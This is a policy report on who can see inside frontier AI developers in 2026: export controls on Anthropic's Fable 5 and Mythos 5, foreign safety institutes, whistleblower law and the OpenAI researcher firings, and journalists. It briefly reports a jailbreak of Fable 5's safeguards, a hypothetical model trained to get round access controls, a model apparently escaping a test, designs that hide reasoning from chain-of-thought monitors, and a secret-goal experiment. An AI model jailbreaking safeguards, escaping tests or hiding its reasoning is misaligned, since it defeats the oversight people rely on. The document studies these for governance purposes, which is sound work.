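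Suppose CAISI tests Northfield's model against a military network and compares the results with intelligence about a foreign hacking group. CAISI could classify the report. Readers would then need a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related need for the information. The US rarely gives foreigners access to classified information, and clearances take time, so most of Northfield's safety team might be unable to read the report on their own model.

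An outside evaluator who helped with the test would face stricter limits than the redactions described so far. METR can publicly object if Anthropic cuts too much from a report, but someone with access to classified information must let the government review related writing before publication and risks prison for publishing anything classified.

Export controls apply to unclassified technology and depend on who receives it. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If Northfield showed a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its California office, that would count as an export to Canada. Whether Northfield needed a licence would depend on the technology and the country.

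The rules exempt US permanent residents, so a Canadian with a green card could read the same file. An evaluator embedded at a developer may have to check its staff's immigration status before giving them technical documents that contain controlled technology. Until June 2026, companies had little reason to think that merely using a chatbot could raise the same problem.

### The June 2026 directive

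Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to stop every foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered people inside and outside the US, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

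The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found in its own tests that less capable models, including its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from foreigners.

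Accounts of the days before the order differ. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its launch. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

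#### Legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction in an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lawfare says these letters take effect immediately, without the usual public consultation, and that Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security notes that the government did not publish its order to Anthropic. But Bloomberg obtained and published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

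The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Reuters reported that Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

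Neither provision obviously supports such a broad order. The military-intelligence rule concerns a defined group of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented, though the law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

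The main legal dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture or code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

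Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay makes a persuasive comparison: people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the US such a program as a deemed export. Commerce's case looks much stronger for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because they receive the technology itself.

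This matters for evaluators because their access ranges from sending prompts to reading internal technical documents. Under the narrower reading, a foreign researcher could send prompts without a licence but might need one to study how the model works. Commerce's reading could require a licence even for sending prompts.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

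#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, and restore access for its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

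In a third letter, on 30 June, he removed the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on model releases. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

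Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. It calls these commitments voluntary and says they build on earlier work, but it made them while Commerce controlled whether it could sell its best product.

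The government has also restricted access without an export order. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the administration's approach as volatile and argued that it undermined global safety and governance. Security sometimes requires officials to move quickly, but they could still have published a summary of their reasons afterwards.

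Members of Congress also had trouble finding out those reasons. Four of them, including the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the agencies and outside evaluators involved, and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export bureau later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. The technical evaluations do not appear to be public.

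#### Foreign evaluators and institutes

AISI was one of the few organisations that tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. The order's wording covered AISI's foreign staff in London as well as foreign customers, and it made no known exception for safety testing. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the models were unavailable worldwide and that the British government was in contact with the US government. She did not say whether AISI had kept any special access, and nothing Anthropic published shows whether it had.

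The partial release probably didn't help AISI, since Anthropic described the approved organisations as American and said it was still trying to restore access for international partners. If so, AISI would have needed a licence until 30 June. The order could also have stopped foreign employees of American evaluators from using the models, but there is no public list of the evaluations the order interrupted.

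Foreign testers had trouble getting access again in September, after the export controls had ended. Anthropic didn't submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI that month, though it had let similar US organisations test the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, didn't have it either.

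The likely cause was a request rather than a legal order. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were anonymous, and British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. If the report is right, the US government can cut off a foreign institute without using export law, because the institute has no right to the models.

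On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan was confident that the access would continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is still unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

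## Employees who pass information to outsiders and whom the law lets them tell

A developer's employees already have much of the information that evaluators and governments have to ask for, but they need to find someone they can lawfully give it to. The law shields them from retaliation or liability only if they make a protected disclosure, which is one whose content, motive and recipient meet the law's conditions. An employee who sends a memo to a regulator may therefore be safe, but may lose their job and face a lawsuit if they send the same memo to a newspaper.

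### Who may receive what

American whistleblower laws give short lists of permitted recipients. California's SB 53 lets certain employees of frontier developers take a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it, according to the text on CounselStack. The developer can't retaliate against them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it.

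SB 53 adds to the protections in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry who report violations of the law. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives some whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret claims. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protect people who report securities violations, including to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum protections for member states to write into national law, and Britain's rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996. The last row below lists a bill that Congress has not passed.

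| Law | Manager | Regulator | Lawyer | Private evaluator | Journalist | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | California's attorney general or a federal authority | Not named | No | No | No |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes | Any government or law-enforcement agency | Not named | No | No | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Not named | Any federal, state or local official, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | No | No | No |
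| US securities rules | Yes, at listed companies | The SEC; at listed companies, also other federal agencies and Congress | Not named | No | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, through the internal channel | Yes | Not named | Only if it runs the employer's reporting channel | On strict conditions | On strict conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if the government has listed it for that subject | Yes | If the employer's procedure allows it; otherwise on strict conditions | On strict conditions | On strict conditions |
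| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | The Justice Department; also Congress | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Employees can normally consult their own lawyer even where a law doesn't list lawyers as permitted recipients, because lawyers must keep what their clients tell them confidential. The laws also differ in whom they cover, what a person must believe to be protected, and what that person can win if the employer retaliates.

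| Law | Who is covered | What they must believe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | They have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A lawsuit, with attorney's fees if the employee wins; a court can also order the developer to stop |
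| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | They have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of law | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages; a penalty of up to $10,000; attorney's fees |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors | They suspect a violation of law, and disclose the secret solely to report or investigate it | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no protection against dismissal |
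| US securities rules | Staff of listed companies and their contractors; people who have reported to the SEC | They reasonably believe the company broke securities law or committed certain kinds of fraud | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled for people who reported to the SEC |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | They have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law that the directive covers | Set by each country, but must include full compensation |
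| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | They reasonably believe that disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed wrong, such as a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety | Compensation, with no upper limit for dismissal; a tribunal can order reinstatement |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | They reasonably believe the information shows an AI security vulnerability or violation | Reinstatement and double back pay |

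None of these laws requires the whistleblower to be right. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an employee who feared that a model would kill ten people could not rely on the part of the law that covers such risks. Britain's law covers a danger to a single person.

SB 53 protects all employees who report violations of its requirements, but it protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. LawAI finds it unclear who counts as covered. An engineer who improves a model's coding ability and happens to notice a danger may not, because assessing such risks isn't part of her job. Earlier drafts covered more people, including contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's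 New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

The older California law, Section 1102.5, covers every employee but has a large exception. It doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade-secret information. An employer could use this exception to defend firing someone who attached technical details to an otherwise lawful report.

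### One memo and six recipients

Suppose an engineer at the California office of Northfield, the invented developer, assesses the risk of serious incidents. She writes a memo about ladder training, the method by which Northfield's model learned to get round access controls, and warns that a stronger model trained the same way could break into hospital networks and kill hundreds of patients. She also writes that Northfield skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework. One page of the memo explains how ladder training works.

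The employee gives the memo to her manager first. SB 53 protects her when she warns of the danger and reports the skipped test, because the law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Her manager already knows about ladder training, so Northfield can't call this a leak.

If her manager does nothing, she can use the anonymous internal process that California law requires large developers to provide. The company must give her monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Northfield still decides whether to stop using ladder training.

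Next, the employee sends the memo to California's attorney general. SB 53 protects her job. The federal immunity should protect her from a trade-secret claim over the page on ladder training, as long as she sends the memo in confidence and solely to report the suspected violation.

If Northfield had run every test it promised, she would be reporting a danger but no violation. SB 53 could still stop Northfield from firing her, but the federal immunity might not cover the page on ladder training, so she would be safer leaving that page out.

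Which agency the employee tells also matters. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient for employees' disclosures. She could tell it about the skipped test under section 1102.5, which covers any government agency, but a warning to it about a danger that breaks no law might not be protected. The SEC would be suitable only if the memo suggested that Northfield had misled its investors, for instance by telling them that its models couldn't escape.

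Her own lawyer can read the whole memo, including the page on ladder training, and advise her on where else to send it. The federal immunity covers disclosures to lawyers, with the same condition about suspected violations. Northfield's lawyers represent the company, so telling them would be reporting internally.

The fourth recipient is an evaluator that Northfield has hired. None of the American laws in the table protects the employee unless Northfield has allowed her to share this material.

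The fifth is a journalist, and none of these American laws protects the employee for telling the journalist. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had given information to a newspaper. Northfield could fire her, sue her for breach of contract, and bring a trade-secret claim over the page on ladder training.

Her earlier reports would still be protected, but that protection would become harder to use. If she showed that her report to the attorney general had contributed to her dismissal, Northfield would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason, and the leak to the journalist would give it such a reason.

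If she worked in Northfield's London office, she might have some protection. She would need to reasonably believe the memo was substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. She would usually also need to have told Northfield or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. An exceptionally serious failure can justify going straight to the press.

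The EU's Whistleblower Directive has similar rules. Someone who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The engineer would need to connect her warning to a breach of EU law that the directive covers, which since August 2026 has included breaches of the AI Act.

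Finally, she might post the memo online. In Britain and the EU, much the same conditions would apply as when she gives it to the journalist, and in the US she would still have no protection. Posting it would also end the secrecy of ladder training, so Northfield could claim more in damages. She would be in much less trouble if she posted only that she considered Northfield unsafe. Balesni, then at OpenAI, did something similar in September 2026 when he posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

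### Whether a private evaluator counts

METR, SecureBio and the other evaluators that developers have hired aren't government agencies and have no authority over the developers' staff, so an employee can't rely on the American laws above when giving these evaluators confidential information. The federal immunity does allow disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that she gave a document to an evaluator to get it to a regulator. She would be taking a considerable risk, especially as the evaluator's contract might forbid it to pass anything on.

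In practice, employees can talk to evaluators because their employer lets them. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's embedded team, except in certain categories, such as model architecture. An employee who thought a new architecture was dangerous could therefore tell the attorney general but not METR, even though METR would probably understand the problem better.

Under British and EU law, a developer can make its evaluator a permitted recipient. In Britain, if an employer's procedure authorises staff to report concerns to an outside body, such a report counts legally as one made to the employer. The EU directive lets a company use a third party to run its internal reporting channel. If Northfield appointed its evaluator to either role, staff in those countries would have legal protection as well as the company's promise.

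If an evaluator's employee found the memo in Northfield's files and sent it to the attorney general, the federal immunity could protect the employee from a trade-secret claim, because it covers any individual. But SB 53 protects only a developer's employees, and Northfield might sue the evaluator for breach of contract. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that block reports of lawbreaking to the government, but a small nonprofit may not want to rely on that in court.

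### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees asked for an independent recipient in 2024, after a dispute over what former staff could say. Departing OpenAI employees had to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had earned. Unlike ordinary non-disclosure agreements, these covered opinions and criticism based on public information. Staff couldn't reveal that the agreements existed.

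Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk.

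Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then dropped them, released most former employees from their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

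Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet illegal.

The letter asked companies to make four commitments: not to enforce agreements that barred criticism over risks; to support a culture of open criticism; to set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise"; and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

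The letter's signatories accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to warn the public. SB 53 later gave some employees an anonymous process inside the company and protection for going to officials. But no American law has added the letter's most original proposal, the independent organisation. The letter didn't specify who would choose this organisation, and if the company did, employees might trust it no more than they trust the board.

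### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with cosponsors from both parties. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) summarises the bill as letting employees take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer.

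The bill's main advance is that it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring them to identify a broken law. Federal employees have had a similar right for decades, but most private employees have not. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states.

They use the Hugging Face attack to show why this matters. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned an agency that a model might escape from its test. The attack fell far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a warning about that kind of incident might not meet SB 53's threshold, though the incident could still count as a substantial and specific danger.

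The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. Whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim but would receive no reward, unlike people whose reports help the SEC collect large penalties, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Legal 500 described his bill as still pending on 5 November.

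Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. If neither the amendment nor the separate bill passes before the session ends in January, supporters will have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

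Even if the bill passed, it would mostly protect people who go to their employer or the government. An employee who told METR or a reporter would still need some other source of protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers. It told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI didn't name the researchers, but *The Wall Street Journal* identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

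Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought. By summer 2026 they were worried about new designs that might let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed that companies agree to avoid these designs, and Balesni wrote a similar proposal for OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story syndicated in Hindustan Times.

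Greenblatt also co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation with two others. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for it, communicated with him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was therefore an approved investigator on that subject but an outside researcher on another. An employee who was allowed to discuss the attack with him could easily have strayed into a subject OpenAI wanted to keep secret, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

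On 1 September The Information reported that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI then looked for the source, including on three researchers' personal phones, and fired all three. The researchers and Greenblatt deny giving The Information confidential material.

OpenAI gave each researcher a different explanation, by their own accounts.

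| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It hadn't approved Signal, but using it wasn't the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had authorisation and removed sensitive details | As for Korbak |
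| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

#### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time and that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

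OpenAI replied the next day. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In the full statement, which Financial Express published, OpenAI added that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable.

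#### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that the three had raised safety concerns inside OpenAI, and the company praised them for it, but they disagree about why the three were fired. OpenAI says it was for mishandling information. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes it was for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni claimed that it was for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest" of the company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

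OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the information was, who received it or which policies the researchers broke. When TechCrunch asked about the policies, OpenAI didn't answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. The researchers say they never received a written explanation either. OpenAI has ruled out Wang's access itself as the problem but hasn't said what the problem was. Companies often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it fired the researchers for bad reasons.

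Neither side has published enough evidence to establish whether the dismissals were lawful. If OpenAI fired someone for giving Greenblatt confidential information without permission, the American laws described above probably wouldn't protect that person, because Greenblatt wasn't one of the recipients they list. If it fired someone for warning managers or executives, SB 53 might apply, but that person would have to show that they were a covered employee, that they had reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic, and that the warnings contributed to the dismissal.

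#### Later developments

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 October. They called the three dismissed employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

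The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any, and there is no public sign that the researchers have sued. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. It hasn't stopped, and in November it signed four assessors, including METR. Apollo may speak only to authorised employees, a rule that is clearer than anything the three researchers had but also lets OpenAI decide which employees talk to Apollo.

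Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, and nobody has surveyed the staff, but employees can't easily avoid repeating the three's mistake if they don't know what it was.

### Wider protection or controlled channels

Supporters of wider protection argue that employees are often the first to see a danger, and that a company can ignore their warnings. Casar's letter cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, the internal warning reached executives but didn't prevent the attack.

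Sayidali and colleagues note that Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the Enron accounting scandal and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. They want lawmakers to act before a similar disaster in AI. In his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI employees from contacting the government, including Congress. That week, 22 groups wrote to the committee in support of his bill.

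Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Wider protection for disclosures wouldn't settle a dispute like that, but requiring the employer to prove its reason would help. California already requires this once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal.

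Developers have good reasons to want some control over where employees take their concerns. A model's architecture may be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and an employee who sends a document to an outside researcher can't control what happens to it next. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. If employees use private chats with disappearing messages, the company can't find out what they shared, and the employees may have trouble proving that they shared nothing secret.

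A leak can make AI more dangerous, because a rival that learns a risky technique works might copy it. After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. The same argument also favours keeping embarrassing decisions secret, but Balesni proposed that companies avoid these designs because of a similar fear of competition.

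These arguments are strongest against publication and weakest against confidential reports to officials. Northfield can fairly object to its engineer posting the details of ladder training online. It has much less reason to punish her for telling an agency about a danger that would kill 30 people instead of 50, or about one she noticed without having the right job title. Congress could protect her in both cases without letting anyone publish a trade secret.

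It is harder to decide whether the law should let employees tell independent evaluators. Evaluators often understand the evidence better than a general law-enforcement office, but they can lose files, and many depend on the developer for future work. A law could name evaluators as recipients if they had good security, promised confidentiality and were allowed to forward serious warnings to a regulator. Without that last condition, an employee might risk her job to inform an evaluator whose contract forbade it to tell anyone else.

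## Journalists' access and the law on publishing leaked information

An American employee who gives a confidential memo to a reporter can be fired and sued. The reporter usually risks much less by publishing it, because he has made no promises to the company and the First Amendment protects the press. But he has no right to see anything inside the company, so he depends on people who are willing to talk to him and on records that courts or regulators make public.

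### How reporters get information

| Route | Who sets the conditions | What the reporter can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and briefings | The company chooses the speaker; both sides agree on what the reporter may quote | That the speaker said it, and whether it fits other evidence |
| Embargoed material | The company, for reporters who accept the embargo | Whatever he can test or show to experts before the deadline |
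| Visits | The company | What people say and do in front of him |
| Confidential sources | The source and the reporter | Whether documents or other people support the account |
| Court records | The judge, who can seal documents | What witnesses swore to and what evidence each side filed |
| Securities filings | Regulators, although the company writes the text | The company's official account, which it can be liable for |

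A company can simply avoid a reporter's question, as OpenAI did when TechCrunch asked about the three dismissed researchers.

An embargo is an agreement not to publish before a set time. It lets reporters read a long technical report and call critics before the company announces it. The company doesn't normally get to edit the article, but it decides who gets the report early and can leave out reporters it dislikes.

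Confidential sources can reveal things that no company would announce. Reuters had seen one contract for its October 2026 story on evaluators' contracts, carried by The Indian Express, so it could describe some terms directly from the document. It relied on unnamed people for its account of the negotiations, which it could not check in the same way, and both companies disputed parts of that account. Readers can compare the sources' account with the companies' but can't judge the sources' motives.

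A leaked document can also prove less than it seems to. In June 2026, The Information reported on a memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" to GPT-5.6. The memo was good evidence of what Altman told his staff, but weaker evidence of what officials had decided. Other reporting added some evidence of the government's role. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, several outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back the model.

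Court cases produce evidence that a company would not volunteer. In spring 2026, witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI testified under oath. Mowshowitz, in *AI #167*, thought the testimony gave the public a more reliable account and some new details, although most of it repeated what people already knew. But lawyers ask about what matters to their case, which here was mainly OpenAI's history and structure, so the record may contain nothing useful to a reporter who wants to know whether a model cheats on safety tests.

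Securities filings can settle questions that other sources leave open, as Anthropic's reportedly did on whether the company had crossed its acceleration threshold. Misleading investors is illegal, so lawyers check these filings carefully. But a company can leave out safety problems that it considers unimportant to investors, and a company that never sells shares to the public may not have to file anything comparable.

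#### Whether any journalist has had an evaluator's access

No developer is publicly known to have given a journalist access comparable to an evaluator's, but the evidence is limited. A reporter working on a book, for instance, could have such access without anyone announcing it.

The two kinds of access differ greatly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its four assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions saved during training), depending on the assessment.

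Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an internal meeting of Anthropic's alignment team that the company let a journalist attend in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher, explained his plan to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training removed it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned him not to assume that he already knew the answer. By attending, the reporter could confirm that Anthropic's researchers were discussing the problem and disagreed about it, but he couldn't check whether the experiment worked.

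### Publishing a leaked document

Suppose a reporter in California receives by mail the memo written by the engineer at Northfield, the fictional developer. The memo contains the warning about hospital patients and a page on how ladder training works.

The engineer may be liable for breach of contract and for disclosing a trade secret. The reporter has no contract with Northfield, but trade-secret law could still apply to him if he had reason to know that she owed the company a duty of secrecy. If every page is marked "confidential", he would have difficulty denying that he did. He would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

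#### *Bartnicki v. Vopper*

The most important case for journalists is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2001. In 1993, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two leaders of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. They were discussing a pay dispute, and one talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who played it on air.

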